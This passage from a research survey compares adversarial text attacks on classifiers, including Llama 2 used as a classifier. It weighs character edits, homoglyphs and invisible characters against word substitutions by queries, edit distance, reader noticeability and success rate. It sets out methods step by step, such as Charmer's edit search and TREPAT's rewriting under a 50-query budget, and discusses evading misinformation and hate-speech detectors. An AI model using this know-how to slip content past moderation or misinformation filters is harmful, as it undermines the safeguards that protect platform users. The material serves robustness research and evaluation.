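Beam search works like greedy search but keeps the eight best partly edited texts at each step. Genetic and particle swarm searches keep 60 edited texts and combine or adjust them for up to 20 rounds.

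All the rows use the same synonyms and the same rules about which ones are acceptable, yet the number of queries differs by a factor of 52 on film reviews and 125 on Yelp. The difference between TextFooler and DeepWordBug is only fourfold, so a character attack with an inefficient search can easily need more queries than a word attack with an efficient one.

More queries produced more successful attacks, but with sharply diminishing returns. On film reviews, particle swarm search used 30 times as many queries as greedy search to raise the success rate by six percentage points. Yoo and colleagues also compared the methods under query limits. For both kinds of review, ranked search did well under a low limit, and greedy and beam search overtook it only when the limit was much higher.

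Ranking the words mattered less here than in DeepWordBug. Visiting the words of a film review in random order took 24 queries instead of 40 and lowered the success rate only from 55.6% to 53.4%. In this kind of search, the attacker tests candidates at every word and keeps only edits that help, so a poor order has a limited effect. On Yelp reviews with a larger set of synonyms, however, ranking raised the success rate from 72.3% to 92.3% and took only 65 more queries.

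Any saving in queries from character edits is proportionally smaller on long texts. Li and colleagues report that BERT-ATTACK, which uses a ranked search, needed an average of 213 queries for news items of 43 words and 1,558 for news articles of 885 words. At one query per word, ranking accounts for about a fifth of the queries on the short items and 57% on the articles. An attacker misspelling words in those articles instead of substituting them would need the same 885 queries for ranking.

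The number of queries also depends heavily on how many words have to change. On the same articles, TextFooler needed 4,403 queries, nearly three times as many as BERT-ATTACK. Both replace words, but TextFooler changed 11.7% of them and BERT-ATTACK only 1.1%. If a character edit damages a classifier's prediction more than a synonym does, the attacker can change fewer words and so use fewer queries, even if each word has as many candidates.

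### Three attacks on five models

The claim comes from an experiment by Vitorino and colleagues, which used reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of 10,662 sentences, half of them favourable. They attacked five classifiers already trained to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones: BERT; RoBERTa, which had more training than BERT; DistilBERT and ALBERT, which are smaller than BERT; and XLNet, a related model trained in a different way.

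All three attacks come from the TextAttack library. BERTAttack is the library's version of BERT-ATTACK, and ChecklistAttack makes only a few kinds of word replacement. TypoAttack inserts, deletes or swaps letters, or replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key.

The figures for words changed and queries are averages, and a word with one altered letter counts as changed.

| Attack | Target model | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
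|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTAttack | BERT | 100% | 3.09 | 135.17 |
| BERTAttack | RoBERTa | 80% | 3.14 | 104.5 |
| BERTAttack | DistilBERT | 100% | 3.08 | 104.86 |
| BERTAttack | ALBERT | 90% | 2.48 | 98.67 |
| BERTAttack | XLNet | 100% | 2.43 | 85.33 |
| ChecklistAttack | BERT | 40% | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| ChecklistAttack | RoBERTa | 20% | 1.15 | 2.25 |
| ChecklistAttack | DistilBERT | 30% | 1.12 | 2.10 |
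| ChecklistAttack | ALBERT | 10% | 1.09 | 2.11 |
| ChecklistAttack | XLNet | 10% | 1.08 | 2.20 |
| TypoAttack | BERT | 50% | 1.58 | 381.10 |
| TypoAttack | RoBERTa | 50% | 1.82 | 356.62 |
| TypoAttack | DistilBERT | 50% | 1.64 | 355.20 |
| TypoAttack | ALBERT | 80% | 1.70 | 339.15 |
| TypoAttack | XLNet | 90% | 1.62 | 362.89 |

On every model, the character attack needed about three to four times as many queries as BERTAttack. The abstract suggests the opposite, that "the character and more constrained attacks" need fewer queries. Only ChecklistAttack, which edits words, needed fewer than BERTAttack.

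The body of the paper agrees with the table. Vitorino and colleagues write there that TypoAttack's query count was substantially higher than BERTAttack's and could make it impractical against a deployed model. (They give its range as 355 to 381, although the table has 339 for ALBERT.)

All fifteen success rates are multiples of ten, which suggests that each one comes from about ten reviews, so a single review moves the rate by ten percentage points. But another column gives an average of 1.06 changed words, which can't come from fewer than sixteen reviews. Perhaps the researchers used more reviews and rounded the rates to the nearest ten. Either way, the success rates are too coarse to show small differences. This matters little for the comparison of queries, where the differences are large and consistent across the five models.

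### Why TypoAttack needed so many queries

TypoAttack follows a procedure that Pruthi and colleagues designed to measure how badly a classifier can fail, not to keep the number of queries low. They try every allowed one-letter edit until one changes the label. If none does, they keep the edit that lowered the classifier's confidence most and try every edit on the remaining words. They describe the result as a worst case and note that a real attacker may be able to query a classifier only a few times.

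According to TextAttack's documentation, the library's typo attack uses a greedy search, while its DeepWordBug and BERT-ATTACK use ranked searches. The comparison of TypoAttack with BERTAttack therefore changes both the type of edit and the search method.

Counting the possible edits gives a rough estimate of how many queries the search adds. The TextAttack code for this attack does not change the first and last letters of each word, words shorter than four letters, or very common words. In "this film has a special place in my heart", it can therefore edit only "film", "special", "place" and "heart", which have 13 interior letters in total. The attacker can make 13 deletions, 13 insertions and 9 swaps, plus roughly 50 replacements, since each letter can be replaced by any of about four neighbours on the keyboard. Searching for one edit therefore takes about 85 queries for this nine-word sentence,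 or about 190 for a 20-word review at the same rate.

This is close to the measured cost. Dividing TypoAttack's queries by the number of words it changed gives 196 to 241 queries per changed word, depending on the model. (The library's default setting allows only one changed word, so Vitorino and colleagues presumably raised the limit.)

BERTAttack's results fit the ranked formula. If ranking takes about 20 queries, the remaining queries amount to 27 to 37 candidates for each changed word. TypoAttack has only about 21 candidates per eligible word, by the count above, but it needs more queries than BERTAttack because it tests candidates for every eligible word.

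With a ranked search, the same typos would probably need fewer queries than BERTAttack's substitutions. Ranking 20 words and then testing 21 misspellings of each of 1.6 to 1.8 words would take about 54 to 58 queries. Nobody measured this in the experiment, and a ranked search might have to change more words to succeed. But the estimate is plausible because DeepWordBug needed 33 queries on similar reviews, although it attacked an LSTM.

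ChecklistAttack makes only two queries because it has few changes to try. It can only expand or contract phrases such as "it's" and swap personal names, numbers and places. Most one-sentence film reviews contain few of these, so after one query for the original text there is often only one candidate to test. TextAttack's code uses the same greedy search for ChecklistAttack and TypoAttack, although the documentation's summary table lists a ranked search for ChecklistAttack. TypoAttack makes more than 150 times as many queries because it has hundreds of candidates to test.

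ChecklistAttack's low success rate has the same cause. Changing a name or a number rarely affects whether a review is favourable, so a good classifier should ignore the change. An attack that runs out of candidates after one attempt will always look efficient because it makes so few queries. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because they differ in which edits they allow as well as in how they search.

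### Ranking words without queries

An attacker who can find the important words another way can skip the n queries used for ranking. Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022), in *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*, did this with a German BERT trained on two collections of social media posts. They ranked words by the model's attention scores, the weights it gives to different tokens when combining information across a text. They either misspelled the top words, using the edits from Pruthi and colleagues, or used a language model to suggest replacements.

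Both of their word-level attacks needed more queries for longer texts. The character-level attack was, in their words, "slightly agnostic to the sequence length".

This appears to support the claim that character edits need fewer queries, and it does show one kind of advantage. When ranking the words uses no queries, an attack needs about kc queries. If that number hardly grows with the length of the text, misspelling the first few words on the list must usually be enough, even in a long post. The word-level attacks probably had to go further down the list, which would also fit their lower success rates.

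But outsiders can't see a commercial filter's attention scores, so they would have to rank the words by querying the filter. This ranking takes more queries for longer texts, whichever kind of edit follows. The German result therefore shows that character edits can reduce the number of queries needed after the ranking, but not that an attacker with ordinary access could avoid needing more queries for longer texts.

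Word-level attacks can partly avoid this. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) took attention scores from a separate model. They trained it on Yelp reviews to attack a classifier of film reviews, and on film reviews to attack a classifier of Yelp reviews. Getting the scores this way requires neither queries to the target nor its training data.

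They also reduced the number of synonyms to test while ranking. For each word, they made a copy of the text with each synonym in its place and used a neural network to turn each copy into a vector u. They then drew five random vectors r and recorded whether each product r · u was negative, which gave each copy a code of five binary digits. Copies with similar meanings tend to share one of the 32 possible codes, so the attacker queries the target with one copy per code and assumes that the others with that code would have had much the same effect.

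They scored each word by multiplying its attention score by the largest drop in confidence that any of these copies caused. On average, their attack needed 75% fewer queries than earlier word-level attacks that used the same synonyms, and its success rate was less than 2% lower. A reduction of this size would bring TextFooler's 126 queries on film reviews down to about 32, close to DeepWordBug's 33, but this is only an illustration because they tested their method on longer texts.

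### What "fewer queries" can mean

Character edits that readers can't see can still take many queries. With the default settings in TextAttack's *Attack Recipes API*, the search that Boucher and colleagues used for invisible edits takes about 320 queries (32 candidates over ten rounds), more than BERTAttack needed on film reviews. The count is high because the search is evolutionary, and an attacker who used the same search to replace words would still need most of those queries.

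When a study reports that an attack needs few queries, the reason may be the search method or the number of candidate replacements. Ranking words instead of testing all of them saves queries for misspellings and synonyms alike. *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes the number of candidates among the choices that strongly affect the efficiency of word-level attacks. Character edits have a modest advantage in this respect, because a few misspellings are often enough to break up a word, while an attacker may have to test dozens of synonyms to find one that the classifier treats differently. The advantage disappears if the attacker tests every possible typo.

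A blind attack needs no queries. Homoglyphs and zero-width characters suit it particularly well. If readers can't see the edits, the attacker can apply them to the whole text without finding out which words affect the classification. Replacing every word with a synonym would also need no queries, but it would probably ruin the message.

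## How small the change is

Researchers also expect character attacks to change less of the text than word attacks do. Whether they do depends on what one counts. Edit distance counts characters and the modification rate counts words, and anyone can compute both from the two versions of a text. Embedding similarity, the usual way to compute the Sim in the definition of an adversarial example, requires a neural network. The network, often one called the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the original text into a vector u and the altered text into a vector v. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

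Sim(x, x′) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, which researchers interpret as the texts having the same meaning. Li and colleagues accepted TextBugger's edits only if the similarity stayed above 0.8. None of these measures involves a reader, so a few researchers have also asked people what they notice.

### One review attacked twice

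*Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems* (Formento, Foo and colleagues, 2023) shows the same film review attacked by TextFooler and by a version of DeepWordBug that only inserts punctuation marks. The review describes "a dark comedy that goes for sick and demented humor simply to do so" and complains that "the movie is without intent". TextFooler replaced "sick" with "psychopathic", "demented" with "coot", "simply" with "honestly", "movie" with "film" and "intent" with "object". The punctuation attack changed "without" to "withou't". Each attack made the classifier label the review favourable.

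| Measure | TextFooler | Punctuation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 5 of 19 (26%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| Edit distance | 32 | 1 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.82 (average over all reviews) | 1.00 |
| What a reader sees | Five correctly spelled words, some of them odd | One misplaced apostrophe |

TextFooler's five replacements have edit distances of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Even replacing "movie" with "film", which few readers would call a change, takes five character edits.

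In this review, the apostrophe is the smaller change by every measure. Across all the film reviews, however, the punctuation attack changed slightly more of the words on average than TextFooler did (18.3% compared with 17.5%), although each punctuation edit adds only one character.

The similarity of exactly 1.00 is suspicious. The encoder probably discards apostrophes before encoding the text. If so, the score shows only that the encoder can't detect this edit. Formento and colleagues themselves call the inserted punctuation very noticeable to a human.

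Misspellings can lower embedding similarity more than word replacements do, even when they change fewer characters. In tests on film-review sentences, *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that DeepWordBug made 3.7 character edits per sentence and lowered the similarity to 0.80, while BERT-ATTACK's word replacements took 12.2 character edits but left it at 0.87. Formento and colleagues found the reverse order. They measured 0.87 to 0.90 for DeepWordBug, above TextFooler's 0.82 on film reviews, perhaps because their search rejects edits that push the similarity below 0.8.

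Misspellings can distort the encoder's score, much as homoglyphs probably distorted BLEURT's. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Perturbations in the Wild* that embedding similarity suits word-level attacks but not character-level ones.

Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, has the same problem. Abad Rocamora and colleagues computed it with GPT-2 for three sentences. "This film is good" scored 137, "This film is bad" scored 237, and "This film is goodd" scored 1,045. A researcher who used perplexity to limit the size of an edit could therefore allow the one that reverses the meaning and reject the one that adds a "d".

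In one experiment, a BERT classifier had to decide how the sentence "Everyone really likes the newest benefits" related to another sentence. BERT-ATTACK changed "likes" to "hates" (edit distance 3), TextFooler changed "Everyone" to "Nobody" (7), and DeepWordBug changed "likes" to "yikes" (1). Each attack altered one of the six words and changed the classifier's answer. The two word-level attacks also changed the sentence's meaning, so a different answer might be correct, whereas a reader can guess that "yikes" should be "likes".

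Human ratings of sentence similarity can be a poor guide to meaning. According to *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), people tend to rate two sentences as very similar when they share many words, even if the meanings differ. This favours synonym attacks, which leave most words unchanged. Raters in the study therefore judged directly whether the changes preserved the meaning.

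### Charmer and the search for the smallest edit

Most character attacks don't look for the smallest possible edit. DeepWordBug ranks whole words and then misspells them, and TypoAttack leaves the first and last letters of each word alone. Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed an attack called Charmer that considers every position in the text and makes one edit at a time:

1. List the positions. A text of L characters has 2L + 1 of them: each character, each gap between two characters, and the two ends. "Hello" has 11.
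2. Put a space in each position in turn and query the classifier. If the position already holds a space, delete it instead.
3. Keep the 20 positions where this probe did the most damage.
4. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet, and also try deleting what is there. A character placed in a gap is an insertion, and one placed over an existing character is a replacement.
5. Keep the one altered text that did the most damage. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise return to step 1 with the altered text, up to a limit of 10 edits, or 20 for news items.

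Damage here means an increase in the margin, which is the highest confidence for any wrong label minus the confidence for the correct label. The attack succeeds when the margin reaches zero. Charmer is a score-based attack because it needs these confidence values. It retests every position after each edit, so it can account for how one edit changes the effect of the next.

The table shows results against BERT on AG-News, which contains news items on four topics, and SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews. "Edits" is the average edit distance. The one-letter typo search is the worst-case procedure of Pruthi and colleagues, on which TypoAttack is based.

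| Attack | AG-News: success rate | Edits | Similarity | SST-2: success rate | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 0.95 | 100% | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| One-letter typo search | 90.0% | 6.3 | 0.86 | 90.9% | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.78 | 81.4% | 3.7 | 0.80 |
| TextFooler | 79.0% | 53.2 | 0.84 | 95.2% | 17.2 | 0.82 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 29.9% | 20.7 | 0.93 | 69.6% | 12.2 | 0.87 |

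On AG-News, Charmer changed about a fourteenth as many characters as TextFooler and still succeeded more often. On SST-2, a single-character edit changed the label BERT assigned to 64% of the sentences it had classified correctly. These sentences average about 106 characters.

Charmer also worked on Llama 2, a much larger chat model used here as a classifier. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran a faster version that looks for positions only within the most important tokens and keeps only one position in step 3. On SST-2 it succeeded on 95.5% of the sentences with 2.6 edits, while TextFooler succeeded on 85.8% with 20.9 edits. BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 57.9% with 12.1 edits, but its similarity was slightly higher than Charmer's (0.86 against 0.83).

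As with query counts, an attack can have a low average edit distance because it succeeds only on easy texts. On QNLI, a dataset of questions and possible answers, the one-letter typo search averaged 1.6 edits and Charmer averaged 1.9, but the typo search succeeded on only 17.7% of the texts, compared with 97.7% for Charmer. Charmer's average therefore includes harder texts on which the typo search failed. Success rates don't explain TextFooler's average of 53 edits on AG-News, where Charmer succeeded on more of the texts with far fewer edits.

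A difficult text can need many more edits than the average. Charmer made more than a dozen edits to one AG-News item about a private space race, turning "Second" into "SeZond" and "Human" into "YuQan". Its most common edits insert punctuation and special characters, such as a dollar sign in the middle of "force", which are easy to see even though the edit distance is tiny.

### What the smallest edit costs to find

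Charmer's steps show how many queries it needs. SST-2 sentences have about 214 positions on average, and the alphabet consists of the 55 different characters that occur in the dataset. Step 2 takes one query per position. Step 4 tries 56 options, the 55 characters and deletion, at each of the 20 positions kept. One edit therefore takes about

214 + 20 × 56 = 1,334 queries

At 1.47 edits per sentence, that comes to roughly 2,000 queries. The real number could be a little lower because some options produce the same text. For example, deleting either "l" in "hello" gives "helo".

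This is far more than the 85 to 135 queries that BERTAttack used on film reviews of similar length in the experiment by Vitorino and colleagues, or TypoAttack's 339 to 381. It is close to the 2,078 that Yoo and colleagues recorded for particle swarm search with synonyms, so the smallest edits are among those that take the most queries to find.

Without the probe in step 2, testing all 56 options at all 214 positions would take almost 12,000 queries per edit. Longer texts also take more queries. The longest AG-News item has 844 characters, and the dataset uses 82 different characters, so a single edit to that item would take about 3,350 queries with the probe.

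An attacker who doesn't need the smallest possible edit can avoid most of these queries. On SST-2, the faster version of Charmer that keeps one position needs 214 + 56 = 270 queries per edit. It still succeeded every time, but made 1.74 edits per sentence instead of 1.47, or about one extra edit in every four sentences. The total falls by three quarters, to about 470 queries per sentence.

Charmer took 1.27 seconds per sentence on SST-2, not much longer than TextFooler's 0.90 seconds. But the researchers ran the classifier on their own graphics processor, which can evaluate many altered texts at once. The difference would be much larger for an outside attacker who had to submit each text to a service.

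### What readers notice

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest of the human studies, but it covers only word-level attacks. Its 378 participants judged film and business reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK. They said whether each review was favourable, whether a computer had altered it, and which words had changed.

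Respondents suspected 60.3% of the altered texts, but also 21.4% of the originals. When they suspected an altered text, they picked out 45.3% of the changed words, or 52.4% if the researchers told them how many words had changed. So replacing words with correctly spelled synonyms does not make an attack hard to notice. However, the questionnaire explained at the start that a program had replaced words in some texts, and someone reading reviews for another reason would probably be less suspicious.

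Participants also labeled the altered reviews less accurately, getting 71.9% right compared with 88.8% of the originals. Their accuracy on altered reviews ranged from 87.5% for one attack to 55.4% for two others, which is little better than guessing. Altered texts that mislead readers about the correct label are not valid adversarial examples.

Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded character attacks, arguing that people detect them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. They didn't test this assumption, and the evidence on typos is less clear.

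Li and colleagues showed 500 original texts and 500 texts altered by TextBugger to 297 crowdworkers, who labelled them and marked anything suspicious or inappropriate. The workers gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones. They found 30.1% of the edits that TextBugger had added and 38.0% of the mistakes that were already in the texts, so the edits were, if anything, harder to notice.

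This doesn't prove that typos are harder to notice than synonyms, because Li's workers marked errors in all the texts, while Dyrmishi's participants picked out changed words only in texts they already suspected. Among TextBugger's edits, word substitutions were the hardest to spot. But TextBugger counts "No" for "no" as a word substitution, and a capital letter is much easier to miss than "coot" for "demented". Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot, followed by look-alike characters. Among the look-alikes, workers mostly caught a zero in place of "o" and seldom a 1 in place of "l".

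Typos with the same edit distance can also look very different. Le and colleagues built an attack called ANTHRO from more than 600,000 misspellings that people had written online. It looks for spellings that sound like the original word and are within a small edit distance of it. Participants saw pairs of altered texts, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger, and chose which was more likely to come from a human. They chose ANTHRO's texts significantly more often, and those texts also preserved the meaning better. For example, participants found "ign0rant" more natural than "ignorajt". Both replace one letter, but people had seen spellings like the first on Reddit or YouTube.

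Formento and colleagues measured how fast two people could read aloud lists of words with characters inserted into most of them. The readers managed 87 words a minute on the unaltered list, 63 when the insertions were all apostrophes, 33 when they were mixed punctuation marks, and 7 when they were letters. Two readers are too few for precise figures, but inserting letters slowed them far more than inserting apostrophes at the same rate.

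There is less evidence on homoglyphs. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023), crowdworkers compared two visually altered versions of a word and chose the more legible one. According to the same paper, the common assumption that changing one or two characters leaves a sentence legible rests largely on intuition. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that some characters listed as homoglyphs of the digit 7 look quite different from it, so an attacker can't assume that every listed homoglyph will escape notice. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026), more than 86% of people could still recognise a message after visible changes to its spacing and layout. These experiments tested whether people could read altered text, not whether they noticed the alteration.

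### Whether fewer edits are harder to notice

The argument that fewer edits are harder to notice is partly a matter of probability. If a reader notices each edit with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one of m edits is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If a reader notices a single edit 30.1% of the time, as Li and colleagues measured, they would notice at least one edit 66% of the time after three edits and 97% after ten. In this range, making fewer edits makes an attack much less likely to be noticed.

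Dyrmishi and colleagues' results fit this model. The share of altered words that people found did not depend on how many words the attack had changed, as expected if p is constant. Readers were more suspicious when more words had changed. But they were no more likely to label the text correctly when fewer words had changed, so a small edit can go unnoticed and still alter the meaning.

The formula also shows why edit counts alone can't determine which kind of edit is less noticeable. In the experiment by Vitorino and colleagues, TypoAttack changed 1.6 to 1.8 words per review and BERTAttack changed 2.4 to 3.1. TypoAttack is less noticeable only if a typo isn't much easier to spot than a word substitution, and the human studies don't give reliable values of p for both under the same conditions.

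For a zero-width character or an exact homoglyph that displays correctly, p is practically zero for a human reader, so the number of edits makes no difference. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* replaced 20% of the characters in its texts with homoglyphs, or about 60 per text. Such a text can look unaltered despite an edit distance of about 60, while a single visible typo has an edit distance of 1 or 2. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), a study of detectors of AI-written text, uses edit distance to set the budget for typos, homoglyphs and invisible characters. Edit distance is a sensible measure of how much the computer's input changes, but not of how much a reader can see.

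For a program that inspects code points, p is close to 1, so using one homoglyph instead of 60 gives the attacker little protection. It helps only if the program allows a few unusual characters, as it might on a multilingual site. Charmer's dollar sign in "force" would pass the program because it is an ordinary keyboard character, but a reader would see it at once.

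## How often the attacks succeed

The clearest evidence that character edits succeed less often than word substitutions comes from BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) built it for *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* and ran eight attacks on four classification tasks, with about 400 texts for each. Of the eight attacks, only DeepWordBug edits characters.

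In the first task, the classifier predicts whether a news article comes from a politically biased source. In the second, it predicts whether a single sentence uses a propaganda technique, such as an appeal to patriotism. The third task is fact-checking, where the classifier predicts whether extracts from Wikipedia support or refute a claim. In the fourth, it predicts whether a Twitter thread began with a rumour.

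Each altered text receives a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = label changed (1 or 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

BLEURT, the neural network also used to evaluate the homoglyphs of Roadhouse and colleagues, measures similarity of meaning. The similarity of characters is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. Changing "heart" to "herat" in the 41-character sentence about the film gives 1 − 2/41, or 0.95, while changing it to "soul" gives 0.88. An attack that fails to change the label scores 0.

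The table compares DeepWordBug with BERT-ATTACK when the classifier is BERT.

| Task | DeepWordBug: labels changed | Queries | BERT-ATTACK: labels changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 29% | 396 | 96% | 648 |
| Propaganda | 36% | 27 | 70% | 80 |
| Fact-checking | 53% | 54 | 77% | 147 |
| Rumours | 23% | 233 | 44% | 774 |

BERT-ATTACK changed more labels than DeepWordBug on every task, but also needed more queries. The gap was widest on news, where BERT-ATTACK changed more than three times as many labels using about 1.6 times as many queries. DeepWordBug's successful edits preserved more of the meaning on news (0.78 against 0.64), but its overall score there was 0.22, compared with 0.60 for BERT-ATTACK.

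These percentages aren't quite success rates, because they count every changed label, including changes that correct a mistake. This matters most for propaganda, which BERT classified poorly to begin with. (In their discussion, Przybyła and colleagues also give DeepWordBug's success as 25% on news and 26% on fact-checking, averaged over four classifiers. Those figures are its BODEGA scores. It changed 33% and 31% of the labels.)

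Vitorino and colleagues found the same order. Their typo attack succeeded less often than BERTAttack on all five models, though by only ten percentage points on two of them.

### One guess per word

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that an attacker sometimes has to change a whole word to change the label. Another explanation is that DeepWordBug tests few misspellings. On fact-checking, it used about 54 queries against each of the four classifiers, although it changed between 6% and 58% of the labels. If it had tested several misspellings per word and stopped when one worked, it would have used more queries on the harder classifiers, so almost all its queries must have gone into ranking the words. BERT-ATTACK tests up to 36 replacements for each word in this software.

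DeepWordBug also seems to stop after a handful of edits. Its successful edits left 96% of the characters unchanged in propaganda sentences, which average 24 words, and 98% in fact-checking texts, which average 41. At about six characters per word, counting the space, that is five or six changed characters per text. A few misspellings change a 700-word news article far less than they change a single sentence. BERT-ATTACK changed about 3% of the characters in the news articles, or around 130 per article.

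Formento and colleagues found that inserting punctuation fooled a classifier more often when the attack tested more positions in each word. They attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews by inserting apostrophes into the most important words in each review. When the attack tried one random position in each word, it succeeded on 53% of the reviews with 29 queries on average. When it tried every position inside the word and kept the best, it succeeded on 77% with an average of 47 queries.

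Ordinary DeepWordBug, which in this version tests four random misspellings per word, succeeded on 48%. It did worse than the apostrophes, perhaps partly because the limit on embedding similarity could reject misspellings but never an apostrophe.

Word attacks also succeed more often when they have more candidate replacements to try. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) doubled BERT-ATTACK's candidates from 36 to 72 per word and relaxed how well each one had to fit. Against BERT, the share of propaganda labels that the attack changed rose from 69% to 80%, and the average number of queries rose from 80 to 114. For rumours, the share rose from 43% to 50%, and the average number of queries from 763 to 1,224.

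Long texts are harder to attack when many passages support the same label. Przybyła and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the low success rates on rumours, since each reply in a thread may contain its own clue. An attacker who disguises five words would then leave most of the clues intact.

Some of BERT-ATTACK's successes are not valid, however. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring examples from its attacks on a small LSTM classifier in each of four tasks, and judged that 14 of the 80 had changed the meaning substantially. In one, the attack changed a claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film to say 1987. The new claim is false, so a classifier that changes its answer to "refuted" is correct.

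These 80 examples were BERT-ATTACK's best by BODEGA score, so the problem is probably worse in the rest. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites an earlier study in which 56.5% of attacks changed the meaning of the sentence, and gives the difficulty of preserving meaning as its reason for using character edits instead. Another 13 of the 80 examples changed individual characters, mostly punctuation, such as a question mark in place of a comma, so part of BERT-ATTACK's success comes from edits that a reader would call typos.

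### When a few words decide the label

The German hate-speech study by Khan and colleagues produced the opposite result. Their character attack succeeded on 73.1% of the posts in one collection, HASOC 2019, and 93.5% in the other, GermEval 2021. Their word attack succeeded on 4.0% and 49.8%. A looser word attack, which didn't check similarity or part of speech, did slightly better, at 8.5% and 60.3%.

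Character edits may work well on hate speech. A post's label may depend on one or two insults, and a good synonym for an insult is another insult, which the classifier has probably also learned to recognise. A neutral replacement might change the label, but it would also remove the abuse. A misspelling can hide the insult from the classifier while leaving it readable.

But the study held the two kinds of attack to different standards. The stricter word attack had to keep the embedding similarity above 0.9363, while Khan and colleagues mention no such limit for misspellings. In one example the attack misspelled ten of a post's 23 words and altered both of its links, though another example needed only two misspellings. The GermEval classifier was also only 69% accurate, so its labels may have been easy to change.

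Their word attacks were also based on BAE, which uses BERT to generate both insertions and replacements. BAE is a weak representative of word attacks. In the BODEGA tests against BERT, it changed 18% of the propaganda labels, half as many as DeepWordBug and about a quarter as many as BERT-ATTACK. DeepWordBug also narrowly beat BAE on fact-checking and rumours. So whether character edits look better than word substitutions can depend on which word attack a researcher picks.

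BODEGA tests more fairly the idea that character edits work better when a few words decide the classification. In a second version of each experiment, Przybyła and colleagues attacked only the misinformation that the classifier had correctly identified. This is closer to what a propagandist wants, and the resulting percentages are true success rates. The table compares the two versions for BERT.

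| Task | DeepWordBug: all texts | DeepWordBug: detected misinformation | BERT-ATTACK: all texts | BERT-ATTACK: detected misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 29% | 20% | 96% | 95% |
| Propaganda | 36% | 64% | 70% | 79% |
| Fact-checking | 53% | 27% | 77% | 62% |
| Rumours | 23% | 56% | 44% | 69% |

DeepWordBug comes much closer to BERT-ATTACK on propaganda and rumours. On propaganda it succeeded 64% of the time with 36 queries, while BERT-ATTACK succeeded 79% of the time with 100. A classifier may label a sentence propaganda because of one loaded phrase, and misspelling that phrase leaves little other evidence. Class imbalance also helps the attacker. Only about 30% of the texts in these two datasets are propaganda or rumours, so a classifier that can't recognise the important words will probably choose the more common label.

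In fact-checking, the same damage usually hinders an attacker who wants to spread a false claim. If a misspelled name in the claim no longer matches the name in the evidence, the classifier is less likely to answer "supported". DeepWordBug could change 53% of all labels in this task but only 27% of those on false claims, so most of its successes must have made true claims look false.

On detected rumours, DeepWordBug had the highest BODEGA score of all eight attacks against BERT (0.39, compared with 0.30 for BERT-ATTACK), because its edits scored much better for meaning. However, Przybyła and colleagues warn that BLEURT, the measure behind the meaning score, is unreliable on Twitter threads, which are far from ordinary prose.

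### Success within a query budget

All these attacks had an unlimited number of queries, so an attack that succeeded here may fail when the attacker can make only a few dozen.

Formento and colleagues tested TextFooler with between one and ten synonyms per word, and their punctuation attack with between one and ten punctuation marks. The punctuation attack succeeded more often with few options, and therefore few queries. TextFooler did better when it had many synonyms.

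At its usual setting of up to 50 synonyms, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 83.8% to 9.4%, a success rate of 89%, with an average of 119 queries. Inserting hyphens and apostrophes reduced accuracy to 17.4%, a lower success rate of 79%, but needed only 75 queries. An attack that could use either punctuation or one of 20 synonyms did better than TextFooler on both measures, succeeding on 91% of the reviews with 105 queries.

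A strict limit changes the results much more. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, repeated the BODEGA tests with at most 50 queries per text. They chose this number because estimates of how many posts social media sites accept from one user range from 10 to 100 a day. They also introduced TREPAT, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite the text:

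1. A program splits the text into sentences or shorter phrases.
2. A language model rewrites each piece in several ways, in a more formal or less formal style.
3. The program compares each new version with the original and separates the differences into individual changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in".
4. It tries these changes on the target classifier, alone and then in combination, and keeps the five most promising texts at each stage until the label changes.

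A simpler version submits the rewritten pieces without separating the changes. The table shows the share of BERT's labels that each attack changed. The figures without a limit come from the original BODEGA tests.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | Simple TREPAT, 50 queries | Full TREPAT, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 96% | 0% | 30% | 19% |
| Propaganda | 70% | 35% | 56% | 39% |
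| Fact-checking | 77% | 31% | 64% | 44% |
| Rumours | 44% | 5% | 17% | 14% |

With a limit of 50 queries, BERT-ATTACK's success rate on news fell from nearly 100% to zero, because it ran out of queries before it had finished ranking the words. A modified version that picked words at random changed 11% of the news labels. On fact-checking, however, picking words at random reduced the success rate from 31% to 17%, because those texts are short enough for at least part of the ranking to help within the limit.

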